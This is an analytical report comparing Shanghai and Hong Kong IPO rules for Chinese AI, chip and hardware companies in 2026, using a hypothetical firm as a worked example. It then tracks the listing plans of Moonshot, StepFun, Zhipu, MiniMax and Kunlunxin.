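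| | Shanghai, fifth listing standard | Hong Kong, Chapter 18C |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum market value | 4 billion yuan | HK$4 billion if commercial, HK$8 billion if pre-commercial |
| Minimum revenue | None | None, but HK$250 million halves the value required |
| Evidence of technology | Benchmark rankings, usage data, core technology, leading position | A minimum share of spending on research |
| Outside investors | Count in the company's favour | Required, unless the company passes the ordinary financial tests |
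| First public draft | When the exchange accepts the application | After the hearing, if the company files non-publicly |
| CSRC decision | After the exchange's committee votes | Before the exchange's hearing |

### An invented company against both sets of rules

Suppose a company called ModelCo trains a language model for hospitals. Last year it had revenue of 190 million yuan and lost 800 million yuan. Its banks expect investors to value it at 6 billion yuan. At the mid-2026 exchange rate of about 0.86 yuan to the Hong Kong dollar, its revenue was about HK$220 million and its expected value is about HK$7 billion.

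| Test | Required | ModelCo | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shanghai: value | 4 billion yuan | 6 billion yuan | Pass |
| Shanghai: product | One model in use at scale | In daily use at 300 hospitals | Probably a pass |
| Shanghai: standing | Near the top of its industry | First in medical tests, little known elsewhere | Uncertain |
| Hong Kong: revenue | HK$250 million to count as commercial | HK$220 million | Pre-commercial |
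| Hong Kong: value | HK$8 billion if pre-commercial | HK$7 billion | Fail |

ModelCo easily meets Shanghai's only financial requirement, but the reviewers could still decide that a medical specialist isn't prominent enough. It doesn't yet qualify in Hong Kong. If its revenue grew by 30 million yuan, though, it would count as commercial, and the required value would fall to HK$4 billion, which it would easily exceed at its current valuation. Waiting for one more set of annual accounts could therefore help ModelCo more than persuading investors to pay a higher price.

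### What each market offers

A mainland listing gives a company access to domestic institutions and millions of individuals, but only limited access to foreign funds. Gordon writes that Hong Kong's investors are much more international, but that mainland money is harder to reach from there. Since January 2025, a US rule has restricted American investment in some Chinese AI and chip companies, including those in Hong Kong, according to Withers' *First public blocking of foreign acquisition on economic security ground* (2026).

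Currency matters if a company has large costs abroad. A Hong Kong IPO raises Hong Kong dollars, which convert freely into other currencies. A Shanghai IPO raises yuan, which a company can use to pay Chinese engineers and buy Chinese chips, but China's exchange controls make it harder to spend that money overseas, such as on renting foreign data centres.

Shanghai investors have paid much higher prices for new AI shares, but most of the benefit didn't go to the companies. Moore Threads sold shares for 8.0 billion yuan in its IPO, and they were worth about 42 billion yuan by the end of the first day. Biren sold shares for HK$5.6 billion in Hong Kong, and they were worth about HK$9.8 billion at the first day's close. Moore Threads couldn't have sold all its shares at the closing price, because scarcity helped push the price up. But if it had received half that price, it would have raised another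 13 billion yuan. A high price after listing still helps a company if it later sells more shares or pays staff in them, and it helps early investors once they are free to sell.

Hong Kong makes it easy to raise more money soon after listing. Zhipu announced its share placement on 9 July, the day after a six-month lock-up ended, and had the money by 13 July, DoNews reported. It had to sell the new shares at 13 per cent below the previous closing price, but they made up only 4.25 per cent of the enlarged company. A company listed in Shanghai normally needs another exchange review and CSRC registration to sell new shares. Raising more money quickly may matter more than the size of the IPO to a developer whose computing bill can double in a year.

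Founders who want to keep control can issue shares with extra votes in either city. Hong Kong lowered its thresholds for this in July to align them with the mainland exchanges, Charltons reports. A company now needs a market value of HK$20 billion, or HK$6 billion with annual revenue of HK$600 million. A founder's shares can carry up to ten votes each, or 20 if the company is worth at least HK$40 billion. The founder must normally own at least 10 per cent of the company, though the exchange may accept 5 per cent if the stake is worth HK$4 billion. ModelCo is valuable enough for the second test but has only about a third of the required revenue, so its founder could hold only ordinary shares.

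Lock-ups depend on where the company is registered as well as where it lists. Early investors in a mainland company that lists in Hong Kong must hold their shares for 12 months, Kenny How of the Hong Kong Securities Futures Professional Association said in Khaleej Times' *Hong Kong IPO pipeline set to suffer amid Beijing's scrutiny* (2026). This seems to conflict with DoNews's statement that Zhipu's original shareholders were free to sell after six months. Zhipu is a mainland company, so the lock-up that ended in July may instead have covered institutions that bought in the IPO. In Shanghai, selected investors sometimes accept much longer periods, such as the three years DeepSeek agreed to when it bought Unitree shares.

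Hong Kong is nominally the faster market. Review takes about five months and no tutoring is required, while Unitree's process in Shanghai took more than 13 months in total. However, the CSRC often takes longer than the exchange to clear a Hong Kong applicant. The CSRC took 190 to 252 days to clear most types of company, and 475 days for those controlled from abroad through contracts, according to Caixin's *Why China Is Cooling on VIE Structures* (2026).

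Companies listing in Hong Kong still need Beijing's approval, because Chinese regulators treat it as an overseas listing. Gordon warns that approval may be hard to get for companies in strategic technologies. In Shanghai, the political risk is that the authorities can slow listings across the whole market. Technology companies raised $15.7 billion from mainland listings in 2023 but only $2.7 billion in 2024, AsiaOne reported in June. By mid-2026 nearly 50 technology companies had applied to list in Shanghai and Shenzhen. A company that spends a year on pre-listing tutoring can't know whether the market will still be as open when it finishes.

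Hong Kong best suits a company that has customers or computing costs abroad, has foreign shareholders who will want to sell, and needs to raise money again soon. MiniMax, which gets 61 per cent of its revenue from outside mainland China, fits that description well. Shanghai suits a company that sells mainly to Chinese customers, spends mostly yuan, and works in a field where the authorities would worry about foreign shareholders. Ho-Yin Lee, a technology banker at Citigroup, told AsiaOne that a mainland listing also brings "great domestic branding". That could greatly help a company that sells to state-owned firms and local governments.

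### Stock Connect and Baidu

A company listed in Hong Kong can sometimes reach mainland investors without a mainland listing. Stock Connect links the Hong Kong exchange with those in Shanghai and Shenzhen, so mainland investors can buy eligible Hong Kong shares through their own brokers, and investors in Hong Kong, including foreign funds, can buy eligible mainland shares. The exchanges decide which shares are eligible.

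Baidu, an internet company that also develops AI models and chips, has its primary listing in the United States, so it mainly follows American listing rules. Its Hong Kong listing is secondary, and Stock Connect excludes secondary listings. In July 2026 Gordon reported that Baidu planned to make its Hong Kong listing primary, which would let mainland investors buy its shares through Stock Connect. Baidu would have to follow Hong Kong's rules in full, but wouldn't have to hold another IPO or leave the US market.

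The July reforms made such a change somewhat easier to plan. The exchange considered its guidance on moving from a secondary to a primary listing too complicated and promised step-by-step instructions, but the requirements stayed much the same.

Stock Connect is only a partial substitute for listing in Shanghai. Mainland investors can use it to trade existing shares but not to subscribe to a Hong Kong IPO, so the company receives no money directly. More buyers may still raise the share price, which helps when the company next sells shares. This may be enough for a company like Baidu, whose shares already trade in two places, but a company short of cash still needs an IPO or a placement.

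### Why an offshore parent became an obstacle

Many Chinese start-ups belong to a holding company registered abroad, often in the Cayman Islands. Bankers call such a company a red chip. Some red chips own the Chinese business directly. In industries where China restricts foreign ownership, such as internet services, red chips usually control the business through contracts instead, an arrangement called a variable interest entity (VIE). The web portal Sina pioneered VIEs for its US listing in 2000, and Alibaba and Tencent later used them.

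The structure was popular because foreign venture funds could invest in dollars and sell their stakes outside China's exchange controls. Companies that used it could also more easily give extra votes to founders and share options to staff. Alternatively, a mainland company can list directly, and its Hong Kong shares are then called H-shares.

Until 31 March 2023, a red chip could list abroad without approval from the Chinese regulator, the CSRC. The main rule change came that day, when the Trial Administrative Measures of Overseas Securities Offering and Listing by Domestic Companies made red chips go through the CSRC as well. Offshore parents remained legal, and for more than two years the CSRC continued to clear many companies that had them. MiniMax listed in January 2026 with a Cayman parent and a VIE.

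In 2026 the CSRC became much stricter without changing the law. In February it cleared Manycore Tech, a software company with a VIE. In March it confirmed that it had told some red chips to unwind their structures, but denied that there was a general ban. It cleared no other red chip for more than four months after Manycore, until it approved the self-driving company Momenta in June (Qi, 2026, *Momenta granted regulatory approval to list in Hong Kong amid rumoured crackdown*). Momenta, which has a Cayman parent, had reportedly filed confidentially in late March and reached its hearing less than three months later.

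In November the CSRC told law firms that red chips established after the 2023 rules must move their parent company to the mainland before listing abroad, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing to bar young 'red-chip' firms from listing outside mainland China* (2026), a Reuters report based on unnamed sources. Most companies that had tried to keep their structures had failed to persuade the regulator that they needed them. The CSRC has not published this guidance. Older red chips can still apply, but they can expect to be asked why they need a foreign parent. If ModelCo had set up a Cayman parent in 2024, it would now have to move that parent to the mainland before listing abroad.

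Red-chip approvals fell sharply, though perhaps less sharply than it first appears. AsiaOne reported that the CSRC had cleared six red chips for Hong Kong by late November 2026, against 50 in 2025. But ION Analytics' *Chinese regulators tighten red-chip IPOs control to close longstanding loopholes* gives figures from the law firm Han Kun with only 29 approvals for Hong Kong in 2025 for companies with offshore parents. The total reaches 50 only when the United States, Singapore and Taiwan are included. On that count, red-chip approvals for Hong Kong fell by about four-fifths. Mainland companies' share of Hong Kong approvals had already risen from 55 per cent in 2024 to 78 per cent in 2025, according to the same figures.

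The authorities had several reasons for acting. China's state planning body was concerned about weak oversight of how red chips spent the money they raised, three people told Reuters in March. Lawyers told ION that Beijing also wanted to limit capital outflows and discourage American funds from investing in strategic industries.

The Manus case may have strengthened that view. Manus is an AI start-up that was founded in China and moved to Singapore. Meta agreed to buy it in December 2025 for about $2 billion. In April 2026 the Chinese authorities blocked the purchase and ordered the parties to reverse it, Withers reports. A lawyer quoted by ION said the deal had shown how hard it was to supervise a company headquartered abroad.

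Unwinding the structure typically delays an IPO by six to 12 months. The company has to negotiate with its foreign investors, move their stakes to a mainland company or buy them out, replace its share-option plans and get money through exchange controls. Caixin lists several possible taxes, including 10 per cent on payments leaving China, 10 per cent on some indirect share transfers and 20 per cent on founders' income. Foreign funds may also find it harder to take their money out when they sell.

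A foreign parent company can also create difficulties for Chinese investors. State-backed funds may need permission to hold shares in a company abroad, according to Caixin's *China's Scrutiny of Offshore Listing Structure Clouds AI Firms' IPO Paths* (2026). New State Council rules that took effect on 1 July 2026 cover outbound investment more systematically and set out legal penalties, according to the law firm Han Kun (2026). A model developer with many state shareholders, such as StepFun, therefore has its own reasons to replace a foreign parent with a Chinese one.

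Not all lawyers recommended restructuring at once. On 1 April the law firm King & Wood Mallesons advised AI companies not to dismantle their structures just because of the market mood. Momenta's approval in June seemed to support this. For companies founded after the 2023 rules, the November guidance made waiting look like a mistake, since those that had started in April could have finished or nearly finished by then. A company that has restructured onshore can apply in either city, so the cost of restructuring isn't in itself a reason to prefer Shanghai. Some investors had prepared for this. Withers reports that deal documents allowing for red-chip, H-share or mainland listings began to appear in 2025.

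### Do "national champions" go to Shanghai first?

Gordon describes a pattern in which companies list on the mainland first if they replace restricted foreign technology or dominate their field. Gordon calls both kinds "national champions" and notes that large internet companies still prefer Hong Kong.

Moore Threads and CXMT fit the pattern, but Gordon uses them to illustrate it, so they are weak evidence that it holds more generally. MetaX, which Gordon doesn't mention, also fits.

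Biren and Iluvatar CoreX do not fit the pattern, although they benefit from the same export controls. The four chip designers split evenly between the two cities, in an industry where the pattern ought to be strongest. The pattern can predict where companies list only if champions are identified by something other than their choice of exchange, so Biren and Iluvatar can't be ruled out as less prominent just because of the exchange they chose.

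Zhipu and MiniMax don't settle the question. Zhipu is on a US trade blacklist and could fairly be called a champion, but it listed in Hong Kong five months before Guideline No. 10 appeared. Hong Kong then offered loss-making model developers a much clearer route to listing. DeepSeek's reported preference for Shanghai is better evidence, because the company could choose between two workable routes.

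Timing may explain where companies listed as much as their importance to the state does. Mainland technology listings were scarce in 2024 and recovered only slightly in 2025, when Chinese technology companies raised $6.6 billion in Hong Kong and $3.6 billion on the mainland. A company that needed money in those years had good reason to choose Hong Kong, however important it was to the state. Shanghai has been a more realistic choice for model developers since June 2026, so the pattern may become stronger. For now, a company's importance to the state makes a Shanghai listing more likely, but its foreign revenue, shareholders and need for cash are better predictors of where it will list.

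### When two listings make sense

A mainland company can list in both cities, with A-shares in Shanghai and H-shares in Hong Kong. Both carry the same claim on the business, but investors can't freely exchange one for the other, so the prices can differ. The company has to satisfy two exchanges and report to two sets of shareholders, and each sale of new shares dilutes the existing owners. A small company with limited cash would struggle to justify the expense of a second listing.

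A dual listing makes sense for a large company that has substantial costs in both yuan and foreign currency, or that has already sold shares in one market and needs a different group of investors. Luxshare and Innolight went from Shenzhen to Hong Kong, where large mainland-listed companies can use the faster review.

Zhipu is taking the opposite order: it is already listed in Hong Kong and wants to add Shanghai. In June it said it aimed to raise 15 billion yuan on the STAR Market. It can also raise large sums in Hong Kong, where its July placement brought in the equivalent of about 27 billion yuan. But a Shanghai listing would bring it domestic shareholders and yuan, and make it less dependent on one volatile market. Baidu's chip unit, Kunlunxin, had a similar plan but had not yet listed anywhere. A person with knowledge of the matter told Reuters that it was waiting for approval to raise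 $2 billion in Hong Kong and also wanted a smaller offering on the mainland.

The CSRC said in June that it would back qualified Hong Kong-listed companies seeking mainland listings. In early August its chairman, Wu Qing, outlined support for these companies to sell both shares and bonds on the mainland, according to China Economic Review's *China to back HK firms for mainland listings* (2026). Earlier measures had mostly helped mainland companies raise money in Hong Kong. A developer that needs cash soon can now list in Hong Kong first and still list in Shanghai later, if it meets the mainland rules when it applies.

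## Moonshot, StepFun, Zhipu and MiniMax

At the end of August 2026, four developers of large AI models besides DeepSeek wanted a new stock market listing. Moonshot and StepFun were still private and wanted to list in Hong Kong. Zhipu and MiniMax already traded there and wanted a second listing in Shanghai.

| Company | Listing sought | Status on 31 August 2026 | Best evidence | By 6 December 2026 |
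|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moonshot | First, in Hong Kong | Preparing, and due to file that week if it had not already | Restructuring since May; press reports of a confidential filing | Filed, according to press reports; aiming to list in the first quarter of 2027 |
| StepFun | First, in Hong Kong | Reported | Press reports; a large funding round in May | Unconfirmed |
| Zhipu | Second, in Shanghai | Preparing | Tutoring reached the acceptance stage on 17 June | Unconfirmed |
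| MiniMax | Second, in Shanghai | Reported | Press reports of preparations since late May | Unconfirmed |

The latest firm evidence on StepFun, Zhipu and MiniMax dates from the summer, so any of them may have been further along by August or December than the table shows. Anyone can check Zhipu's and MiniMax's progress on the Shanghai exchange's website, but StepFun could file confidentially in Hong Kong. The table omits SiliconFlow, which filed in Hong Kong on 30 June, because its business is running models for customers, not training them.

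### Moonshot's new money and new structure

Moonshot AI is a Beijing company that makes the Kimi chatbot and the models behind it. Yang Zhilin, a researcher who had worked at Google and Meta, co-founded it in early 2023. At the end of 2025 Yang said the company was in no hurry to go public, according to LatePost's *月之暗面向港交所秘密交表，正式启动 IPO* (2026). By late March it had discussed an offering with Goldman Sachs and China International Capital Corp (CICC), according to people familiar with the talks cited in China Daily's *Moonshot is said to consider Hong Kong IPO as AI stocks flourish* (2026).

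Moonshot's Kimi once had more than 20 million monthly users, but by the end of 2025 it had lost over half of them as DeepSeek grew, according to Sacra's company profile *Moonshot AI*. Moonshot did better abroad, where its revenue overtook its Chinese revenue in February 2026. Its annualised revenue passed $100 million in early March, reached $200 million in April and passed $300 million in mid-June.

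In May Moonshot raised more than $2 billion at a valuation of over $20 billion, up from about $4.3 billion at the end of 2025. China Money Network's *Moonshot AI Firm Files for Hong Kong IPO, Eyes $3 Billion Raise* (2026) names the main investors as the food-delivery company Meituan, the state-owned telecom operator China Mobile and the private equity firm CPE. Alibaba, Tencent and the venture funds IDG Capital and HSG had invested earlier. *Moonshot AI seeks $30bn valuation, 7x jump in six months* (Dina, 2026) reports that by 8 June Moonshot was seeking another $2 billion at a valuation of $30 billion, in what would be its third round in six months.

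In the week of 19 May, the company also emailed shareholders that it would start dismantling its red-chip structure, which had an offshore parent, according to CnTechPost's *Kimi creator Moonshot revamps corporate structure to prepare for Hong Kong IPO* (2026). It wanted to satisfy Chinese regulators, who were scrutinising companies with foreign parents much more closely. China Mobile's arrival may have been another reason, since a foreign parent can be awkward for state-backed investors.

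By starting in May instead of waiting for the CSRC's November guidance on newer red chips, Moonshot saved six months. The guidance could easily have applied to it, because the company was founded at about the time of the 2023 rules on overseas listings.

### The July plan

Moonshot released its Kimi K3 model on 17 July. Two days later the press reported that the company had asked investors to approve a resolution for a Hong Kong listing. *China's Moonshot plans IPO in 6 months after AI breakthrough* (2026), a reposted news report, cited people familiar with the matter who said that an IPO could come within half a year and that a funding round then closing might value the company at more than $30 billion. National Business Daily's *月之暗面或最快6个月内完成港股上市* (2026) also reported the resolution, citing its own source. Moonshot didn't respond to the newspaper.

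This was better evidence than most leaks about listings, because a company has usually settled on a plan by the time it asks its shareholders to vote. Moonshot was also restructuring, so it clearly counted as preparing to list.

The date was much less firm. The sources thought six months was the earliest possible, but some headlines reported it as a deadline. Stanciuc (2026) also reported, in *Moonshot plans to list in Hong Kong within six months*, that the company had been preparing to list before K3 came out. The model's reception therefore doesn't explain why Moonshot wanted to list, though it helps explain the price.

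Reports of the July funding round give different figures for that price. Jiang (2026), in *China's Moonshot AI accelerates fundraising push ahead of planned IPO*, put the valuation at $30 billion. Dina (2026), in *Moonshot chases $50bn valuation with a double raise*, gave $31.5 billion, and JRJ's *月之暗面秘密交表港交所启动IPO 投前估值500亿美元* (2026) gave $35 billion. The $31.5 billion figure is the pre-money valuation, and the $35 billion figure is the post-money valuation, which includes the little over $3.5 billion that Moonshot raised. Jiang's figure is probably the pre-money valuation, rounded.

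### Why the valuation rose to $50 billion

Moonshot's next round valued it at $50 billion pre-money, 43 per cent more than its post-money valuation of $35 billion in July. Comparing the two rounds' pre-money valuations gives a rise of 59 per cent, but this overstates the gain because it includes the $3.5 billion that investors put in during the July round.

On 22 July, five days after K3's release, TechNode's *Moonshot AI reportedly plans final pre-IPO round at $50 billion valuation* (2026) said that talks would begin in August. Moonshot had therefore picked the $50 billion valuation before it had a full month of revenue from the new model.

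JRJ reported that orders in Moonshot's July round came to more than three times the original target and that the company closed the round early. If the target was the $2 billion reported in June, investors offered more than $6 billion and Moonshot accepted a little over half. Some of those who missed out would have been willing to pay more a few weeks later, particularly in a round that looked like the last chance to buy before the IPO.

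Moonshot's K3 model has 2.8 trillion parameters, the adjustable numbers that a model learns in training. China Money Network describes it as the largest open-weight model in the world, meaning that anyone can download it. Moonshot's own assessment was that only Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 were more capable overall. Kitson (2026) also wrote in *Moonshot AI reaches valuation of $50 billion and targets IPO* that K3 rivalled the American companies' models on several important benchmarks.

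On 18 July Moonshot's president, Zhang Yutong, wrote on social media that annualised revenue from businesses had multiplied since the release. That claim was based on one day of sales, which is a very weak basis for a yearly figure. Still, demand was strong enough that Moonshot temporarily stopped taking new subscribers to keep computing power for existing ones, LatePost reported. More than 70 per cent of new users after the launch came from outside China, according to Sacra.

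Sacra puts the $50 billion valuation at roughly 50 times August's annualised revenue. That implies annualised revenue of about $1 billion, more than three times June's figure. Revenue had therefore grown faster than the valuation, as the table shows. The March valuation comes from National Business Daily.

| Period | Annualised revenue | Valuation | Valuation as a multiple of revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
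| March 2026 | $100 million | $18 billion | 180 |
| April–May 2026 | $200 million | $20 billion | 100 |
| June–July 2026 | $300 million | $35 billion | 117 |
| August–October 2026 | About $1 billion | $50 billion | 50 |

Moonshot's valuation did not change again after TechNode's *Moonshot AI reportedly opens pre-IPO round at $50 billion valuation* (2026) appeared on 5 August. The round closed at about $50 billion two months later, while shares in Zhipu and MiniMax fluctuated sharply over the same period.

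Zhipu and MiniMax are the obvious comparisons for judging whether Moonshot's $50 billion valuation was reasonable. In early September Zhipu had a market value of about $66 billion, or 41 times its August annualised revenue. MiniMax's was about $14 billion at the end of August, or 18 times. At Zhipu's multiple Moonshot would be worth $41 billion, and at MiniMax's only $18 billion. Moonshot may deserve a higher multiple if it is growing faster, but Zhipu's revenue was also growing fast. Private investors seem to have paid that much because they expected the IPO to go very well.

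Comparisons like this are rough because the companies may not be measuring the same thing. They all use the abbreviation ARR, which LatePost notes has two meanings. Annual recurring revenue traditionally covers only subscriptions, which are fairly steady from month to month. Annual run rate scales all recent revenue up to a full year, including one-off projects and pay-as-you-go use. Zhipu and MiniMax have not made clear which they mean. A published prospectus would clarify which one Moonshot means.

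This kind of growth is also expensive, because every extra request to Kimi uses computing power. In early September, Moonshot was discussing deals in which Microsoft, Amazon and Google would host K3 on their own clouds in exchange for a share of the revenue. These deals would let Moonshot sell to customers it lacked the chips to serve itself.

### The September filing

On 2 September LatePost reported that Moonshot had confidentially submitted its A1 application "this week". That week began on Monday 31 August, so the company may have filed on that day or on either of the next two. Moonshot is therefore classed here as preparing on 31 August.

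Moonshot told LatePost that it did not comment on market rumours and had nothing to disclose. In August it had denied a rumour that it would file that month, according to TechNode's *Moonshot AI reportedly submits confidential Hong Kong IPO filing* (2026). The change from a denial to "no comment" is a small sign that the later report of a filing was right. Reuters also reported the filing and named Goldman Sachs, CICC and Deutsche Bank as the banks, according to China Money Network's *Moonshot Files Confidential Hong Kong IPO, Eyes $3 Billion Raise* (2026).

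Moonshot hoped to raise about $3 billion, two and a half times what Zhipu and MiniMax together had raised in their IPOs. At a valuation of $50 billion, it would need to sell only about 6 per cent of its shares. China Money Network says Moonshot had already raised more than $5.5 billion privately. The May and July rounds alone come to that much, so the total is probably higher.

Hong Kong's financial tests were no obstacle for Moonshot, which was worth almost 50 times the higher of the two minimum valuations under Chapter 18C. Satisfying the CSRC was harder. The Information's *Moonshot AI Files Confidentially for Hong Kong IPO* linked the company's difficult path to the regulator's new demands on offshore structures.

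It's unclear how much of the restructuring was complete by then. The Information treats it as finished, but according to Sacra, the Wall Street Journal reported in mid-November that Moonshot was still completing a restructuring. Both may be right, since a company can move its legal parent fairly early and then spend months on the rest. The six months from May to November are also at the short end of the usual range for this work.

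### Adding Shanghai

On 10 September, Ruberry relayed a report that Moonshot was exploring an IPO in Shanghai as well as Hong Kong (*Chinese AI startup Moonshot reportedly eyes Hong Kong, Shanghai dual-listing*, 2026). According to Ruberry, Moonshot is considering Shanghai because it needs cash and too many other companies are waiting to list in Hong Kong.

The need for cash is the more convincing of the two. A Shanghai listing would give Moonshot access to a separate group of investors, and completing the restructuring it began in May would remove the main legal obstacle. Moonshot would also do well on some of the STAR Market's criteria for model developers, which include download rankings.

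Moonshot would not list sooner in Shanghai, though, because it would first have to go through tutoring. If it had registered for tutoring on the day of the report and moved at Unitree's pace, its shares would have started trading in late October 2027. An early Shanghai application would also make its draft prospectus public, even if its Hong Kong filing was still confidential.

Hong Kong suits Moonshot better because most of the company's growth is abroad. Moonshot seems much more likely to hold a Hong Kong IPO first and a Shanghai one later, the order Zhipu has chosen, than to hold both at once. Its Shanghai plan has been reported but not confirmed.

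### Did the July expectation hold?

As the July reports said it would, Moonshot filed in Hong Kong about six weeks later. It closed its last private round in October. Ifeng's *月之暗面完成IPO前融资 估值500亿美元 拟明年第一季度香港上市* (2026), which relays a Bloomberg report, says the company was ready to begin sounding out investors that month. It now hoped to raise up to $5 billion.

The six-month timetable, which would have meant trading by about 19 January 2027, proved less reliable. Moonshot did not file until the start of September, so a normal review of 100 business days would have lasted until late January. In early September the trade publication IFR still thought a listing was possible in the fourth quarter of 2026, according to The Standard's *Moonshot AI to go public in Hong Kong as early as Q4*. By October the target was the first quarter of 2027, and people close to the company said even that might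 change.

The CSRC could push the date back further. At its usual pace of 190 to 252 days, it would clear Moonshot between about 10 March and 11 May 2027, and the hearing and share sale would come after that. A first-quarter listing therefore requires the CSRC to move at least as quickly as usual. It was quicker than usual with Momenta.

In September, China's internet regulator began investigating whether Moonshot and DeepSeek had sent sensitive user data to Anthropic's models, according to The Information's *China Probes DeepSeek, Moonshot Over Potential Data Leaks to Anthropic*. Kitson expected the inquiry to put the timing and valuation of Moonshot's listing in doubt. US officials had separately accused Moonshot of copying American technology.

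Moonshot had almost certainly not listed by 6 December, since its restructuring was still unfinished in mid-November and it was aiming to list in early 2027. The July reports were right that it intended to list in Hong Kong, but the date they gave was perhaps two or three months too early. Under Hong Kong's new 12-month rule, its application would not normally lapse until about September 2027.

### StepFun

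StepFun is the other private developer expected to list in Hong Kong, but much less is known about its plans. In May it completed a funding round of nearly $2.5 billion, which would take its total for the year above 20 billion yuan (about $3 billion), according to JRJ's *就等梁文锋敲钟了* (2026). The article, published on 15 July, says the company's IPO is drawing closer but gives no bank, date or sum.

In August, Yicai listed StepFun and Moonshot among the companies preparing to list in Hong Kong. Without a named adviser or a documented restructuring, StepFun's listing counts only as reported. Its $2.5 billion round could even suggest that it won't list soon, since it can now wait for a better market. But its investors will eventually want a way to sell, and the new ones probably paid a price that assumed an IPO.

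If StepFun has to replace a foreign parent company first, its listing could be another six to 12 months away. By July, no firm information had come out that would let an outsider date the listing, so there was no definite expectation to check in December.

### Zhipu's second listing

Zhipu's plan to list in Shanghai is much better documented. National Business Daily ran a headline about its STAR Market plans on 2 June. JRJ reported that the status of Zhipu's pre-listing tutoring changed to "acceptance" on 17 June, the day the Shanghai exchange published its guideline for model developers. Tutoring takes months, so Zhipu must have started well before the guideline appeared, but the guideline gave it a clearer route to listing.

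Zhipu intends to raise up to 15 billion yuan. That is more than it raised from private investors before its Hong Kong IPO (over 8.3 billion yuan) and in the IPO (the equivalent of about 3.7 billion) combined. The sale would dilute current shareholders only slightly, because at Zhipu's mid-August market value it would amount to less than 4 per cent of the company.

Zhipu set that target before its July share placement, which raised nearly twice as much. The placement alone would cover almost seven years of adjusted losses at the first-half rate, so Zhipu hardly seems to need another 15 billion. It may be planning to spend far more on computing, and LatePost reported on 10 August that it had put more than 50,000 Chinese-made AI chips into use. If it has no such plan, Shanghai's main attraction must be its domestic investors.

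At Unitree's pace, the exchange would accept Zhipu's application around mid-October 2026 and trading would start around March 2027. On that timetable, Zhipu would still have been preparing its application on 31 August but could well have filed by 6 December. It may be faster, because its accounts and governance have already been through a listing review in Hong Kong, or slower, because the exchange has little experience of judging language models. No confirmed filing date is available, so it is unclear whether Zhipu kept to the pace investors expected in July.

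### MiniMax's second listing

MiniMax had been preparing for a mainland listing since late May and was pressing ahead in July, according to JRJ. The article gives no sum or reason and doesn't mention tutoring, so MiniMax ranks below Zhipu in the table, even though investors often speak of the two together.

MiniMax's need for money is clearer. At the rate of its first-half adjusted loss, the proceeds of its Hong Kong IPO would last about a year. It also had some of the $1.5 billion it raised before listing. Another share sale in Hong Kong would be less attractive than it was for Zhipu, because MiniMax's shares had fallen so much since March.

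A Shanghai listing suits MiniMax less well in other respects. Most of its revenue comes from outside the mainland, where yuan are hard to spend. Its Hong Kong-listed parent is also a Cayman company, a problem Zhipu doesn't have. MiniMax would have to restructure, which would now involve public shareholders, or persuade the mainland authorities to accept its current structure.

MiniMax's plan could therefore take much longer than Zhipu's, even though the same rule change helped both. In July the press expected both companies to move quickly, but there was very little evidence for this in MiniMax's case, because no public record showed that it had reached any particular step of the Shanghai process.

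## Chip, memory, robot and hardware companies waiting to list

Kunlunxin, Baidu's AI chip unit, was the largest of the hardware companies below that were not yet trading on 31 August 2026. It wanted to list in Hong Kong and Shanghai. Most of the others were much smaller suppliers that had applied to list in Hong Kong around 1 July.

| Company | Product | Market | Status on 31 August 2026 | Latest known step by then | Sum sought | By 6 December 2026 |
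|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kunlunxin | AI chips | Hong Kong | Filed, assuming it renewed its January application | Baidu said on 18 August that the process was continuing | $2 billion | Unconfirmed |
| Kunlunxin | AI chips | Shanghai | Preparing | Tutoring began on 7 May | Less than in Hong Kong | Unconfirmed |
| Kinwong Electronic | Circuit boards | Hong Kong | Filed | Applied between 29 June and 5 July | Not known | Unconfirmed |
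| Linktel | Optical modules | Hong Kong | Filed | Applied on 29 June | Not known | Unconfirmed |
| Lontium | Video and data chips | Hong Kong | Filed | Applied on 30 June | Not known | Unconfirmed |
| Haote | Energy systems for data centres | Hong Kong | Filed | Applied on 30 June | Not known | Unconfirmed |
| Adaspace | AI satellites | Hong Kong | Probably filed | Not known | HK$750 million (raised) | Listed on 13 November |

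The table gives no offering size for the four suppliers because draft prospectuses in Hong Kong normally leave it out. Adaspace's status is inferred from its listing date. It began trading in mid-November, and the review usually takes five months, so it had very probably applied before the end of August.

The table omits Enflame, a Shanghai designer of AI chips, and YMTC, a Wuhan company that makes flash memory, which keeps data when the power is off. Their status on 31 August is unconfirmed, as is that of robot makers other than Unitree, but they may still have planned to list. AsiaOne reported in June that "robotics startups" had applied to list in Shanghai and Shenzhen, so Unitree was probably not the only robot maker to apply.

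### Kunlunxin's two applications

Baidu started Kunlunxin in 2012 as an internal department and later made it a separate company, according to Yang's *消息称百度旗下昆仑芯瞄准 500 亿美元估值，计划赴港 IPO* (2026). Baidu still owned 57.67 per cent of it in May 2026. Yicai reported that Kunlunxin has delivered several clusters of around 10,000 of its P800 chips since 2025, and that its customers include internet, financial, energy and manufacturing companies.

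Kunlunxin's revenue was more than 1 billion yuan in 2024 and more than 2 billion in 2025, according to press reports summarised by DoNews. The 2025 figure appeared in mid-December, so it must have been partly a forecast. Kunlunxin filed confidentially, so its profits or losses will stay private until it publishes a prospectus.

The first reports of a listing, in early December 2025, said that Kunlunxin would apply in 2026 and complete its IPO in 2027. On 17 December, DoNews reported that it was about to finish converting into a joint-stock company, the legal form it needed to sell shares to the public. Baidu replied that it was still evaluating the idea. Kunlunxin submitted its A1 application in Hong Kong on 1 January 2026. Baidu itself announced the filing, so it is much better documented than Moonshot's.

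Kunlunxin also began tutoring for the STAR Market on 7 May. According to Reuters, it was still waiting for approval in Hong Kong in late June.

Kunlunxin's January application should have lapsed on about 1 July under the six-month limit then in force, too early to benefit from the August extension. But on 18 August Baidu executives told analysts that the listing process was moving forward. The most likely explanation is that Kunlunxin had submitted a new application, which it could have done without public notice. If it renewed in early July, the application would remain valid until about July 2027. If it had not reapplied, it was only preparing to list in Hong Kong as of 31 August.

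### A valuation of HK$50 billion or $50 billion

Reports of Kunlunxin's value differ widely. A $283 million private funding round, completed by the time the company filed in January, valued it at about 21 billion yuan (roughly $3 billion). In May DoNews reported that it might be worth HK$50 billion (about $6.4 billion). On 28 June The Information reported a target valuation of $50 billion, citing two sources.

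The repeated "50 billion" looks like a confusion of currencies, and some headlines made it worse. The Straits Times' *Baidu's AI chip unit Kunlunxin targets $64.6 billion Hong Kong IPO* (2026) gives the same target in Singapore dollars. The target is for the value of the whole company, not the amount it wants to raise. Reuters couldn't verify it, and the later articles that repeat it all rely on The Information.

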